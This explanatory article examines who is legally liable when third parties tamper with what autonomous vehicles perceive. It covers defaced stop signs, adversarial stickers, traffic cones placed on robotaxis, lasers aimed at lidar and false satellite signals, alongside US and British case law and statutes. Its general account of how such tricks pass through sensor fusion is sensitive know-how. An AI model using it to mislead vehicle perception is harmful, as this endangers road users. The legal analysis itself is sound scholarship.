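# Legal liability when third parties tamper with what an autonomous vehicle perceives

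## Tampering, the parties involved and the legal ideas needed

Liability for tampering with what an autonomous vehicle perceives is a problem in accident law. It arises when, for example, a third party alters a road sign, paints a false lane line or shines a laser at a sensor, and a self-driving vehicle that is working as built injures somebody. The person who interfered is the obvious one to blame, but the injured person might also claim against the company that designed the vehicle, the company that runs it, an insurer, or the public body in charge of the road. The growth of driverless services has made this a practical problem. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that vehicles run by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had covered more than 270 million miles without a driver by early December 2026 and were adding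 about 4 million a week.

Autonomous vehicles have an automated driving system, which is hardware and software that drive without a human controlling or watching. Driver assistance steers or brakes for a person who must keep watching the road and may notice that a sign looks wrong, whereas nobody in a robotaxi is responsible for watching.

### Tampering and hacking

Tampering means changing the surroundings or signals that a vehicle senses, without breaking into its software. Hacking usually means breaking into a computer system. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) contrasts tricking a machine with hacking it. In one of its hypothetical cases, the founder of a driverless car company learns how to deface a stop sign so that a car's detector mistakes it for a speed limit sign. He suspends his own fleet and defaces the stop signs near a competitor's plant, and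 one of the competitor's cars runs a stop sign and hits another vehicle. According to the paper, the main federal anti-hacking statute in the United States would almost certainly apply if he had caused the same crash by altering the car's software. It is unclear whether the statute also covers defacing a sign.

The Law Commission of England and Wales and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2022) distinguishes hacking, which falls under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, from defacing signs or white lines, which falls under a road traffic offence of causing danger. British statute uses "tampering" more narrowly, to mean interfering with a vehicle's brakes or other parts of its mechanism. In the wider sense, a person can tamper without going near the vehicle.

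Tampering takes four main forms. One is defacing or removing an official sign, and the founder in the hypothetical case defaces one. Some defacement is crude and would mislead a human driver too. A physical adversarial attack is more selective, changing a real object so that a machine misreads it, often while people still read it correctly.

A tamperer can also add a false object or marking. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that in Denver in the autumn of 2026 a man repeatedly pulled his car in front of Waymo vehicles and then set orange traffic cones around them. Although the cones were real, they falsely indicated that the road was closed, and the vehicles stayed put because they are programmed to treat cones as marking a no-go zone.

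Outside interference with a sensor corrupts its measurement of the road scene without changing the scene itself. The Law Commissions give the example of using a laser to confuse lidar, which itself relies on laser light.

The last kind is falsifying a signal. Fake satellite signals, for instance, can lead a vehicle to miscalculate its position. Hacked traffic lights are a borderline case. *Hacked Autonomous Vehicles* (Winkelman, Buenaventura and colleagues, 2019), a study from the research organisation RAND, describes a hypothetical attack in which hackers take over the system that manages a city's traffic lights and cause crashes at intersections. The hackers have broken into the traffic lights but not the vehicle's software, and the vehicle responds correctly to a green light that really is showing, so from the vehicle's side this is tampering rather than hacking.

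### From sensors to a driving decision

Most self-driving vehicles turn measurements into movement through a series of steps. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on sensors, lists these as perception, localization (working out where the vehicle is), prediction, planning and control. In Waymo's well-documented system, cameras detect colour and lettering, so they can read street signs and traffic lights. Lidar measures the three-dimensional shape of the surroundings by timing the return of laser pulses. Radar measures distance and speed and keeps working in rain and fog. Before opening its service in a new area, Waymo also makes a detailed map of lane markers, stop signs, kerbs and crosswalks. The vehicle locates itself by matching this map to what its sensors detect, so it doesn't rely solely on satellite positioning. The software then identifies the objects around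 the vehicle, predicts the paths they may take, and chooses a speed and path for the vehicle. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate layer checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Not every manufacturer builds vehicles this way. Waymo describes whether cameras alone are enough and whether a vehicle needs a detailed map as the two most heavily debated questions in the industry's history.

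The four kinds of tampering affect this chain at different places. A defaced sign affects it through the cameras, since lidar and radar contribute little to reading what is printed on a sign. If the map records a stop sign at that corner, the system has evidence against the camera's reading. But the map should not always override the cameras, because roads change, and a vehicle that relied on its map over its cameras would drive past a temporary stop sign put up that morning. Waymo treats the map as one more input alongside the sensors.

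A false object also enters at perception, and whether the vehicle's sensors can expose it depends on what it is made of. Cones are solid, so all the sensors that detect them will give consistent readings. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of attacks on vehicle cameras, describes fake pedestrians shown on electronic displays. Such an image has the colours of a person but not the solid shape, so lidar can provide evidence that it is fake, which a vehicle with only cameras would lack. A laser aimed at the lidar, however, corrupts the shape measurements. A false satellite signal enters at localization, so the vehicle may identify everything around it correctly and still place itself in the wrong lane.

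Misleading one sensor therefore does not necessarily cause a crash. Zhang and colleagues stress that an error matters only if it survives the combining of the sensors and the later steps, and changes what the vehicle physically does. Once an error has passed the combining step, though, little may stop it. *SoK*, a separate survey of 48 studies (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), points out that each step in the usual design relies on the output of the one before, and that an attacker can target the combining step itself. Testing is needed to show how often such errors get through on real vehicles, which affects almost every legal argument about who should pay.

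### The parties

The tamperer is the third party who makes the change, out of malice, as a prank or in protest. The manufacturer is the company that designs the vehicle or its automated driving system and puts it on the market. The operator runs the vehicle on the road and usually has an insurer. One company can have two of these roles, as Waymo does by designing its driving system and running the taxi service. In other cases the roles are divided among more parties. The British Law Commissions recommended that one body answer to the regulator for each self-driving vehicle, and accepted that this body might be a vehicle maker, a software designer or a joint venture between them. For hacked vehicles, Winkelman and colleagues expect lawsuits to name vehicle manufacturers, software makers, distributors, owners and operators. They also count government agencies as potential defendants where infrastructure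 is unsafe.

The road authority is the public body that puts up and maintains signs, signals and markings. It often learns of problems from the public. In 2026 a resident of Austin, Texas, filed a request, listed by Austin 311 as *Traffic Sign Maintenance*, asking the city to cut back a plant that was hiding a stop sign. The resident wrote that a Waymo had missed the sign, accelerated through the intersection and nearly hit people in the crosswalk. This is one person's account, and the incident did not involve tampering. But the request gave the city notice that a vehicle had reportedly missed the sign, and a report of vandalism would put a road authority in much the same position.

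### Negligence, strict liability and punishment

A claim for compensation after a crash usually falls under tort law, the rules on remedies for wrongful or injurious acts. In the United States this is largely state law, and judges made much of it case by case. Its most familiar part is negligence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), an injured person claiming negligence must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed them a duty and breached it, that they suffered an injury of a kind the law recognises, and that the breach caused the injury. The standard case is a driver who hits someone while looking at a phone.

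Causation has two parts. First, the breach must be a "but-for" cause, which means that the injury would not have happened without it. In a tampering case this test may exclude hardly anyone, because the crash might not have happened if the tamperer had left the sign alone, the manufacturer had built a vehicle that could cope with an altered sign, or the road authority had repaired the sign sooner. Narrowing the list of responsible parties therefore depends mostly on the second part, proximate cause, which requires a connection between breach and injury that is direct enough, as a matter of public policy, to justify holding the defendant responsible. A court may decide that a later act by someone else, such as a crime, is a superseding cause, which ends an earlier party's responsibility.

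Foreseeability is important here because defendants are typically liable only for injuries they could reasonably have anticipated. For hacked vehicles, Winkelman and colleagues expect much to depend on whether the same weakness was already known to have been exploited. Their study concerns hacking, but the reasoning applies equally to a painted sign because it does not depend on how the attacker interfered with the vehicle.

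Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. The main example is product liability, under which a person injured by a defective product can recover from the commercial seller however careful the seller was. The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) describes product liability as covering injury to a buyer or a third party, so a pedestrian or cyclist who never dealt with the manufacturer can bring a claim. One reason courts give for the rule is that a business can often bear or insure against the loss better than the person it injures.

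Even under strict liability, the injured person has to show that the product was defective when the defendant sold it and that the defect caused the injury. An altered sign is not part of the vehicle, so the dispute is likely to be about a design defect, a flaw that makes the product's design legally unsafe. Courts often test for one by asking whether a reasonable safer design existed, which makes cost and foreseeability relevant again. According to Winkelman and colleagues, negligence and strict liability both require weighing how foreseeable an attack was against the cost of less vulnerable technology, and in practice the two can be more alike than their names suggest.

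All of this is civil law, in which the injured person sues and the usual remedy is money. Compensatory damages are meant to cover the person's losses, including harm such as pain that is hard to measure in dollars. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes to punish the offender, and a conviction can bring a fine or prison but does not in itself compensate the victim. The two overlap somewhat. American courts can award punitive damages in a civil case for especially bad conduct, and one statute can create both criminal and civil liability. The federal anti-hacking act that Calo and colleagues discuss, for example, carries prison terms of up to 20 years and also lets victims sue.

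Criminal and civil liability also do not always go together. In Denver, the district attorney's office declined to press charges over the cones and eggs because it saw no damage and so no crime, though it kept collecting evidence. Waymo put its costs at roughly $2,000, Tangermann reported. The prosecutors' view that there was no crime does not determine whether the company could sue for that sum.

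### An invented crash

The hypothetical case below provides common facts for comparing the competing rules. A teenager with $20,000 and no other means alters a stop sign. Somebody reports the damage to the road authority. Two days later, the sign is still altered when a robotaxi that is working as built approaches. Its automated driving system reads the sign as a speed limit, so the vehicle does not stop and hits a cyclist, who suffers a $1,000,000 loss.

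Most of the law and writing on autonomous vehicles concerns road vehicles, though Zhang and colleagues also include drones and ground robots in their survey. Khan and colleagues cover only road vehicles because they travel fast, carry passengers and mix with other traffic.

There are four competing views on who should be responsible for the cyclist's loss. On the first, the tamperer should be responsible, having chosen to create the danger. On the second, the manufacturer should be, because it decides how robust the vehicle is, meaning how safely it can keep driving or stop when someone has manipulated what it perceives. On the third, the operator or its insurer should pay the cyclist first and then recover what it can from the others responsible. On the fourth, responsibility falls to public authorities, which would maintain the signs and set the standard of robustness that vehicles must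 meet.

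## The view that the person who tampers should answer

The case for holding the tamperer responsible starts from choice. In the invented crash, the manufacturer and the road authority were both providing something useful, and a critic can say only that each should have done its job better. The teenager was doing nothing useful and could have left the stop sign alone without giving anything up, and anyone who has used a road knows what a stop sign is for. If the manufacturer has to pay instead, it pays for somebody else's wrong and will probably pass the cost on to passengers who had no part in it.

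This view also requires little new law. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission concluded that most conceivable forms of interference with automated vehicles were already crimes in Britain. Obstructing the highway and damaging a vehicle are offences whether or not the vehicle has a driver. A motorist who cuts in front of a self-driving vehicle to make it react commits the offence of driving without reasonable consideration for others. The Commissions therefore proposed only fairly minor amendments.

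### American law on damaged signs

American states have their own offences of interfering with traffic signs. Section 21464 of California's Vehicle Code prohibits defacing, damaging, knocking down or removing an official traffic control device, or attaching any material to one, without lawful authority. A wilful violation brings a fine, and can also bring imprisonment if it injures or kills somebody. Section 316.0775 of the Florida Statutes covers altering, defacing, knocking down or removing a sign, and attempts to do so. Its penalties come from Florida's criminal mischief law, which grades offences mainly by the cost of the damage. Putting up a sticker that a road crew can easily peel off may therefore be a minor offence there, even at a dangerous intersection. Neither state requires proof that the offender meant to hurt anyone.

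When somebody dies, prosecutors can also charge homicide. The Supreme Court of Utah considered such a case in *State v. Hallett* (1980). One evening in September 1977, Kelly Hallett and another man bent a stop sign over until it was parallel to the ground. At about nine the next morning, Betty Jean Carley drove past the bent sign into the intersection, where another car hit hers broadside. She died a few hours later. The state charged Hallett with manslaughter, and a judge without a jury convicted him of the lesser offence of negligent homicide, a misdemeanor.

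For that offence, it was enough that Hallett should have been aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and that his failure to see it was a gross departure from ordinary care. He did not have to intend harm or even notice the danger. The trial judge could reason that everybody knows why stop signs stand at particular intersections, so removing one sets a trap for other people.

On appeal, Hallett argued that Carley had broken the chain of causation by speeding. Another motorist had testified that Carley passed him some distance before the intersection while he was driving at the limit of 25 miles per hour. The court replied that this did not prove she was still speeding when she reached the intersection, and that even if she was, it was reasonable to assume she would have obeyed the sign had it been standing. The court added that a person who wrongfully creates a dangerous condition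 can be the proximate cause of an injury even if a later negligent act contributes to it, as long as the later act can reasonably be expected to follow.

The general principle carries over best to automated vehicles. The natural result of removing a stop sign is that some vehicle will fail to stop, and the tamperer's responsibility is much the same whether a person or a computer is driving. In the invented crash, the teenager could argue that a better-designed robotaxi would have handled the altered sign correctly. Under *Hallett*, that argument would probably fail, because a vehicle missing the sign is a foreseeable result of altering it. The manufacturer could still be liable, since an injury can have more than one legal cause.

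Justice Hall, the only one of the five justices to dissent, thought there was reasonable doubt about causation. The crash happened in broad daylight, the bent sign was still marginally visible, and the word "Stop" was painted on the road in large letters. The law required drivers to take care even at an unmarked intersection, and the witnesses agreed that Carley had not tried to brake. A lawyer defending the teenager could make similar points about a robotaxi, for instance that its map recorded a stop sign at that corner. The decision binds only Utah's courts, and courts elsewhere could find the dissent more convincing on different facts.

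### The Florida stop-sign case

Identifying the tamperer can be much harder than it was in Utah. The National Registry of Exonerations, an American database of wrongful convictions, describes a crash in Hillsborough County, Florida, shortly before midnight on 7 February 1996. Three 18-year-olds drove into an intersection without stopping, and a semi-truck that had the right of way hit their car and killed them all. Police said somebody had removed the stop sign, which was lying out of sight at the side of the road.

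Two months later, police charged Christopher Cole, Nissa Baillie and Thomas Miller, who were 19 or 20, with manslaughter and grand theft. The three admitted stealing many signs and throwing some into a creek after the crash. But they said the thefts took place at least a week before the crash, and they denied touching the sign at that intersection. The prosecution said they were stealing it when another vehicle came along, so they fled and left it on the ground.

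The evidence about timing conflicted. A friend of the defendants testified he believed the thefts had happened the night before the crash. An expert for the defence thought something had pushed the signpost over. Another witness had seen a semi-truck backing towards the sign on the day before the crash, and found the sign on the ground when he returned after lunch. In May 1997 the jury convicted all three. The friend then said he had lied because the prosecutor threatened him, which she denied. The judge refused a new trial and sentenced each defendant to 15 years in prison, though they stayed free on bond while they appealed. In 1998, several more witnesses said the sign had been down for days before the crash, and some said they had reported this to detectives and prosecutors.

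In *Cole v. State*, the Florida District Court of Appeal reversed Cole's manslaughter convictions on 28 February 2001 because of the prosecutor's closing remarks to the jury, citing *Miller v. State*, its decision in a co-defendant's appeal. Cole's lawyer had not objected to the remarks at trial, but the court held that in an "extremely close case" they amounted to fundamental error. It rejected Cole's other argument, that the trial judge should have acquitted him of manslaughter. Baillie's manslaughter convictions were also overturned, and in May 2001 the prosecutors dropped the manslaughter charges against all three defendants. They performed community service for the thefts.

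The reversal did not reject the idea that taking down a stop sign can be manslaughter. The problem was proving who took this one down and when. If the semi-truck knocked it over, there may have been no tampering. If it had been down for days, whoever was supposed to put it back might also be liable. A robotaxi's recordings might narrow down when a sign changed, but would not necessarily show who changed it.

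### Section 22A of the Road Traffic Act

In England and Wales, the offence in section 22A of the *Road Traffic Act 1988*, which Parliament added in 1991, deals with danger on the road more directly than a law about damaged signs. It applies to a person who causes anything to be on or over a road, interferes with a motor vehicle, trailer or cycle, or interferes with traffic equipment. Traffic equipment includes anything that a highway authority has lawfully placed on or near a road, and the court presumes that the placing was lawful unless somebody proves otherwise. Interference can be direct or indirect.

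The person must act intentionally, and without lawful authority or reasonable cause. It must also be obvious to a reasonable person that the act would, in the circumstances, risk injury to somebody on or near the road or serious damage to property there. In deciding what would be obvious, the court takes account of anything the accused knew, such as that robotaxis used a particular junction.

The offence requires an intention to interfere, not an intention to cause the consequences. In the invented crash, the teenager meant to alter the sign, and most people would see the danger in altering a stop sign. That would be enough for a conviction even if the teenager never thought about cyclists, and even if no crash had followed. The position is less clear when a change deceives only machines, because a reasonable person might see nothing dangerous in the sign. Under the *Road Traffic Act 1991*,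 the maximum penalty is seven years in prison.

Some respondents to the Law Commissions' consultation worried that the offence might catch mechanics and software developers. The Commissions thought that the words "lawful authority or reasonable cause" gave enough protection. They acknowledged a debate about whether either phrase is a defence on its own, or whether somebody with authority who makes a vehicle dangerous also needs a reasonable cause. In the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's analysis of the responses, *Automated Vehicles Consultation Paper 3* (2022), the engineering company HORIBA MIRA uses Boolean logic to argue that an act without "authority or cause" lacks both, so having either is a defence. The Commissions decided against an extra defence for repairs approved by the manufacturer, partly because they knew of no prosecutions under section 22A of people working on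 their own vehicles.

The breadth of section 22A matters because narrower offences can miss automated vehicles. The Laser Misuse (Vehicles) Act 2018 covers shining a laser at a vehicle only if the beam dazzles or distracts a person in control of it, or is likely to, and a robotaxi has no such person. The Law Commissions considered that section 22A would cover a laser aimed at lidar if the danger was obvious.

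Section 22A does not extend to Scotland, which instead has a common law offence of culpable and reckless conduct. That offence is flexible enough to have covered a farmer who lawfully set fire to a field and did nothing when the smoke drifted across a road. One vehicle stopped in the smoke and another ran into it. The Commissions first proposed extending section 22A to Scotland, but dropped the idea after the Faculty of Advocates, the Scottish bar, argued that a new statutory offence would add uncertainty and complicate prosecutions.

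### The aggravated offence in section 22B

If a breach of section 22A kills somebody, prosecutors in England and Wales can also charge unlawful act manslaughter, which means causing a death by committing a dangerous crime. They did so successfully in *R v Meeking* (2012). According to the Law Commissions, critics of that case object that section 22A is essentially a crime of negligence, because the test is what a reasonable person would have realised. The critics think unlawful act manslaughter should rest on intention or recklessness. Gross negligence manslaughter would have been a better charge, but the Commissions considered its boundaries uncertain. The law firm Burges Salmon pointed out that no form of manslaughter covers a victim who survives with serious injuries.

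The Commissions therefore recommended an aggravated version of section 22A for interference that results in an automated vehicle killing or seriously injuring somebody. They expected it to deter people from interfering with road signs, white lines and traffic lights, and to meet public demands for accountability. In the published analysis, 60 of 63 responses (95%) were in favour, although the Commissions' final report gives the figure as 91%.

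There was less agreement about what the offender should have to intend. The Commissions proposed that an intention to interfere should be enough, as in section 22A, and 45 of 64 responses agreed. Five AI, a self-driving software company, worried that an act as trivial as scuffing a white line could lead to a very serious conviction. Zurich Insurance wanted proof of an intention to compromise the vehicle's safety. Cycling UK feared that intention would be too hard to prove and suggested that courts infer it unless the defendant could explain the act in some other way. The Commissions kept their proposal. The requirement of obvious danger seems to partly answer Five AI's concern, since scuffing a line would often not meet it.

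Parliament enacted the offence in section 54 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which adds section 22B to the 1988 Act. The prosecution would have to prove that the defendant committed an offence under section 22A, that this caused an authorised automated vehicle to commit a traffic infraction, and that the infraction caused death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is 14 years in prison, twice the maximum under section 22A.

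The Commissions' recommendation did not require a traffic infraction, and adding that requirement could narrow the offence. Suppose a fake pedestrian makes a robotaxi brake hard, and the car behind hits it and injures a passenger. The robotaxi may not have broken any traffic rule. Even in the invented crash, a defence lawyer might argue that a sign altered beyond recognition no longer required anybody to stop.

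Some of those who supported the offence also thought it was unfair to single out automated vehicles. Nova Modus, a respondent, argued that a special punishment made little sense because the public might often be unable to tell an automated vehicle from a conventional one. The Commissions saw merit in covering all vehicles, but conventional vehicles were outside their terms of reference, so they could only urge the government to consider it. Section 22B covers only authorised automated vehicles, so the maximum sentence for altering a stop sign could depend on which vehicle reached the junction next. If a human driver missed the sign and seriously injured the cyclist, the maximum under section 22A would be seven years, compared with 14 if an authorised robotaxi did so. The objection is hard to answer because the tamperer's act and the cyclist's injury are the same in both cases.

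Section 22B was not yet in force in May 2026. Even if ministers bring section 54 into force, the offence will have no practical effect until vehicles are authorised, and the power to authorise them is in Part 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which was still not in force on 12 June. *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), published by the law firm Simmons & Simmons in late July, does not list section 54 among the provisions that had taken effect. It also describes a government pilot scheme under which the first self-driving passenger services were due to start later in 2026. Robotaxis may therefore carry passengers in Britain for some time while section 22A and manslaughter remain the main charges against anyone who causes a fatal crash by tampering.

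### Tampering with the vehicle and tampering with the road

Section 25 of the 1988 Act creates a lesser offence, with a maximum fine of £1,000 according to Cycling UK's consultation response. It covers getting on to a motor vehicle, or tampering with its brakes or another part of its "mechanism", without lawful authority or reasonable cause. Respondents worried that a court might read "mechanism" to mean only mechanical parts. Section 55 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* extended the word to include equipment that lets something other than a person in the vehicle control its motion, or helps it to do so, and the software and data stored in that equipment. The change took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. Someone who sprays paint over a robotaxi's cameras now probably commits this offence even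 if prosecutors cannot prove danger.

The Commissions also asked whether section 25 should cover infrastructure outside the vehicle, and an overwhelming majority of respondents said yes. The insurer Direct Line pointed out that a vehicle's sensors might be unable to read a tampered sign that a person could still understand. Transport for London was most concerned about temporary signs and traffic lights at roadworks, because an automated vehicle might obey a sign that a human driver would recognise as tampered with.

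The Law Commissions nevertheless refused. They reasoned that section 22A already covered dangerous interference with infrastructure, and that other statutes covered criminal damage and unauthorised access to software. That left only conduct too minor to count as damage and not dangerous enough for section 22A, such as splashing mud on a road sign, which they did not think the criminal law should cover. This reasoning is sound for changes that people can see are dangerous, but weaker for Direct Line's example, because a small removable sticker might do no lasting damage and look harmless while still misleading a vehicle.

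### Suing the tamperer

The cyclist could sue the teenager for compensation in negligence, and in the United States the sign-tampering statute would help. Many state courts treat an unexcused breach of a safety statute as negligence in itself if the legislature meant to protect people like the claimant from that kind of accident. Others treat the breach as evidence of negligence for the jury to weigh. Laws against altering stop signs exist to prevent collisions at intersections, so the cyclist should benefit under either approach. *Hallett* was a criminal case, but its reasoning about causation would also help, because a civil claimant faces a lower standard of proof.

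A criminal court can also order a convicted offender to pay restitution for the victim's losses. This saves the cyclist a separate lawsuit, but restitution usually covers financial losses such as medical bills, not pain. It also depends on a conviction, so the court cannot order it if the prosecution collapses, as the Florida one did.

The teenager's parents are another possible source of money. American courts do not generally hold parents liable simply for being parents, but parents can be liable for their own carelessness, for example if they knew their child had been altering signs and did nothing. Most states also have laws that make parents pay for a child's wilful or malicious acts, but these laws usually cap the amount, and some apply only to property damage.

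The family's home insurance might cover the claim, since such policies often include liability to other people, but they normally exclude injuries that the insured person expected or intended. The teenager intended to alter the sign but perhaps not to hurt anyone, and courts have disagreed about whether the exclusion requires an intent to harm or only an intent to do the act. A prank is therefore more likely to be covered than an attack, even though the victim of an attack has the stronger case against the tamperer.

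Without money from parents or an insurer, the cyclist can collect at most the teenager's $20,000, which is 2% of the $1 million loss.

### Whether prison can do what damages cannot

This shortfall leads to the main objection to relying on the tamperer, which is that many tamperers are likely to be judgment-proof (too poor or too hard to identify to be made to pay damages). In its response to the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, the insurer NFU Mutual mentioned the difficulty of recovering money from individuals who tamper with vehicle systems. Recovery is probably harder still when someone tampers with a sign, since they can be far away when the crash happens. The Denver prosecutors' decision not to bring charges over the cones and eggs suggests that identifying someone is not always enough either.

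Defenders of the view can reply that criminal law addresses this problem, because a person with no money has little to fear from a million-dollar judgment but may well fear prison. The reply is somewhat persuasive for people who plan ahead, such as a saboteur or a protester who weighs the risks. The Law Commissions relied on deterrence when they recommended the aggravated offence, and several law firms agreed, although they were all judging how people would behave rather than measuring it.

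The threat of prison still depends on catching people. If the police catch one tamperer in a hundred, a 14-year sentence averages about seven weeks for each act of tampering. If they catch one in ten, a seven-year sentence averages more than eight months. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that better detection could achieve more than the higher maximum in section 22B.

Deterrence also requires the tamperer to see the danger. The law firm Pinsent Masons told the Commissions that people may not understand how their interference could affect an automated vehicle, at least while the technology is new. Hallett and his friends seem to have been thinking about mischief, not the next morning's traffic. Both *Hallett* and section 22A allow courts to punish people who should have recognised a danger but did not. That may be fair, but the threat of punishment is least likely to deter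 those people.

A long prison sentence can make matters worse for the cyclist, because a prisoner earns very little money to pay a judgment. The cyclist will bear most of the loss unless someone other than the tamperer is also liable.

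## Whether laws written for human drivers cover deceiving a machine

Relying on the tamperer has a second weakness besides the tamperer's lack of money, because the law may not clearly prohibit the tampering. Legislatures wrote most road offences assuming that a person would read the sign or look through the windscreen. These offences best fit acts like altering a stop sign, as the teenager did in the invented crash. They fit less well when somebody puts a small sticker on a stop sign that people still read correctly, uses a T-shirt or private billboard to display a pattern that misleads machines, aims a laser at a driverless car, or places a traffic cone on a robotaxi.

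Gaps in the criminal law can also make it harder for victims to get compensation. In the United States, a breach of a safety statute can help prove negligence. Without one, an injured cyclist has to show that a careful person would have foreseen the danger, which is harder when the act looked harmless.

### A sticker on a stop sign

California's sign offence covers the sticker most clearly, because it prohibits attaching any material to an official sign, whether or not anyone misreads it. Florida's covers altering or defacing a sign. A defence lawyer could argue that the sticker does neither if every driver can still read the sign, but in ordinary English a person can deface something without making it illegible. In England and Wales, section 132 of the Highways Act 1980 makes it an offence, punishable only by a fine, to fix a picture, sign or other mark to a structure on a highway without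 consent or a reasonable excuse.

The more serious offence of causing danger to road users, in section 22A of the Road Traffic Act, depends heavily on what the person knew. Most people would see no obvious danger in a small sticker, but the test takes account of the accused's own knowledge. Someone who had tested the design on a similar detector would know that cars might mistake the stop sign for a speed limit, and anyone who knew that would see the danger. A football fan who put a club badge in the same spot would probably not be guilty, even if a car reacted the same way. That seems fair, but prosecutors would need evidence such as test images or messages to prove what the person knew.

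### Patterns on clothing and billboards

Many American states ban imitation signs. Section 21465 of California's Vehicle Code prohibits displaying an unofficial sign or device on or in view of a highway if it imitates or resembles an official one, or attempts to direct traffic. Florida has a similar ban in section 316.077. The words "in view of" can cover signs on private land, so a billboard showing a lifelike stop sign would probably break both laws.

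An abstract pattern that a detector reads as a stop sign is harder to bring under these statutes, because people see only decoration. Neither statute specifies whether the resemblance has to be apparent to a person. A court would probably judge it from a human driver's viewpoint, since that is the natural reading and American courts tend to resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The ban on attempting to direct traffic gives prosecutors a better argument, because it depends more on what the person was trying to do than on what the pattern looks like. It would still apply more readily to a billboard designed to stop passing robotaxis than to a shirt somebody wore on a walk.

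In England and Wales, a billboard on private land is not "on or over" the road, so prosecutors using section 22A would have to argue that the pattern interferes with a motor vehicle. That argument is plausible. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission described using a laser to confuse a lidar as an example of interfering with the vehicle itself, so physical contact seems unnecessary. The danger would depend on the place, since sudden braking is much more dangerous on a motorway than in a car park.

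Many American states also have an offence of reckless endangerment, which covers conduct that puts others at risk of serious injury. It usually requires that the person knew of the risk and ignored it. Somebody who designed a shirt pattern to make cars brake in fast traffic could be guilty, but a customer who bought the shirt because it looked good probably would not be.

### A laser aimed at a driverless car

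Britain's *Laser Misuse (Vehicles) Act 2018* applies only if the beam dazzles or distracts "a person with control of the vehicle", or is likely to. As the Law Commissions concluded, the Act therefore does not cover a beam that blinds every sensor on an empty robotaxi, however dangerous that is. Where the Act applies, the maximum sentence is five years in prison, and prosecutors do not have to prove that the beam endangered anyone.

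Concern about lasers pointed at aircraft prompted the Act. It specifies who has control of an aircraft, including anyone on board who monitors the controls, and who has control of a ship, but not who has control of a road vehicle. A robotaxi company may have staff who assist its vehicles remotely, and a washed-out camera picture might distract them. But it would be a stretch to say that someone who only advises a self-driving vehicle has control of it.

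Some automated vehicles will carry a "user-in-charge", which the statutory definition quoted in SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* describes as a person who is in a position to exercise control of the vehicle but is not controlling it. Section 49 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* treats the user-in-charge as the driver for the purposes of any enactment. A court might rely on that to bring a dazzled user-in-charge within the 2018 Act, even though the 2018 Act refers to control and not to driving. That reading would not cover a beam that hit only a lidar on the roof and went unnoticed by the user-in-charge.

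Section 22A can fill the gap in England and Wales, but only if the danger was obvious. Most people know that a laser can dazzle a driver, but fewer know that it can confuse a lidar, and a prankster may assume that shining one at an empty car is harmless. Parliament could extend the 2018 Act to cover beams that interfere, or are likely to interfere, with the equipment that controls a vehicle. This would restrict very little legitimate activity, since few people have a good reason to point a laser at traffic and the Act already has a defence of reasonable excuse.

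### A cone on a robotaxi

Placing a cone on a robotaxi does not deface any sign. It might count as displaying an unofficial traffic device under a law like California's, but that description better fits a row of cones across a lane, because no human driver would take a single cone on a bonnet for an instruction.

The cone is not always dangerous either, because a robotaxi that stops in a quiet side street is mainly a nuisance. One that stops in a fast lane or in front of an ambulance puts people at obvious risk. Criminal damage is also a poor fit. The Law Commissions cite one case in which water-soluble paint on a pavement counted as damage and another in which spit on a raincoat did not, because it was so easy to remove, and a cone is even easier to remove.

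The lesser British offence of tampering with a vehicle's mechanism, in section 25, requires more than touching the vehicle but does not require danger or lasting damage. Covering a sensor with a cone might qualify, since the offence now extends to the equipment that controls an automated vehicle. It is less clear that the offence would apply if the cone touched no equipment and the vehicle stopped only because its software treats cones as barriers. The simplest charge in Britain may be obstructing the highway, which does not depend on deceiving a machine.

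### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The US federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, could in theory cover all four acts. Calo and colleagues give arguments for and against applying it to their example of a founder who defaces stop signs near a competitor's plant. The relevant offence is knowingly causing the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally causing damage, without authorisation, to a protected computer.

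The competitor's car almost certainly contains a protected computer. The definition includes any computer used in or affecting interstate commerce, and courts have applied it to ordinary mobile phones.

To establish transmission, prosecutors would argue that the defaced sign transmits false information to the car. They could cite *United States v. Mitra*, in which the court accepted that a radio signal jamming a police dispatch and emergency call system was a transmission. Calo and colleagues observe that courts tend to interpret the Act broadly when public safety is at stake. But the founder sends nothing to the car; he changes an object that its cameras later see. Calo and colleagues think it feels like a stretch to equate this with a denial-of-service attack, which floods a computer with traffic until it stops working.

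The Act defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of a system, its programs or its data. Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, argue that tricking a model into a wrong answer does not meet this definition, because it does not delete or corrupt anything and leaves the system as usable as before. Their argument concerns a customer who sends misleading images to an online recognition service, so it applies only partly to a road, where a wrong answer can wreck the car. Prosecutors could also cite *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union*, in which the court found damage because large volumes of calls and emails had reduced a company's ability to use its systems. Using a sign to immobilise a whole fleet would resemble that case more than using one to cause a single misreading.

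Lack of authorisation may be the hardest element to prove. The car's cameras take in whatever is in front of them, and the founder does not bypass a password or other barrier. In *United States v. Kane*, a man found that he could make a poker machine declare him the winner by pressing its buttons in a particular order. The court agreed that the machine was a protected computer but would not apply the Act, because he had not circumvented any security. The founder could argue that he had not done so either. Prosecutors would reply that nobody authorised him to alter a stop sign, but that restriction concerns signs rather than computers.

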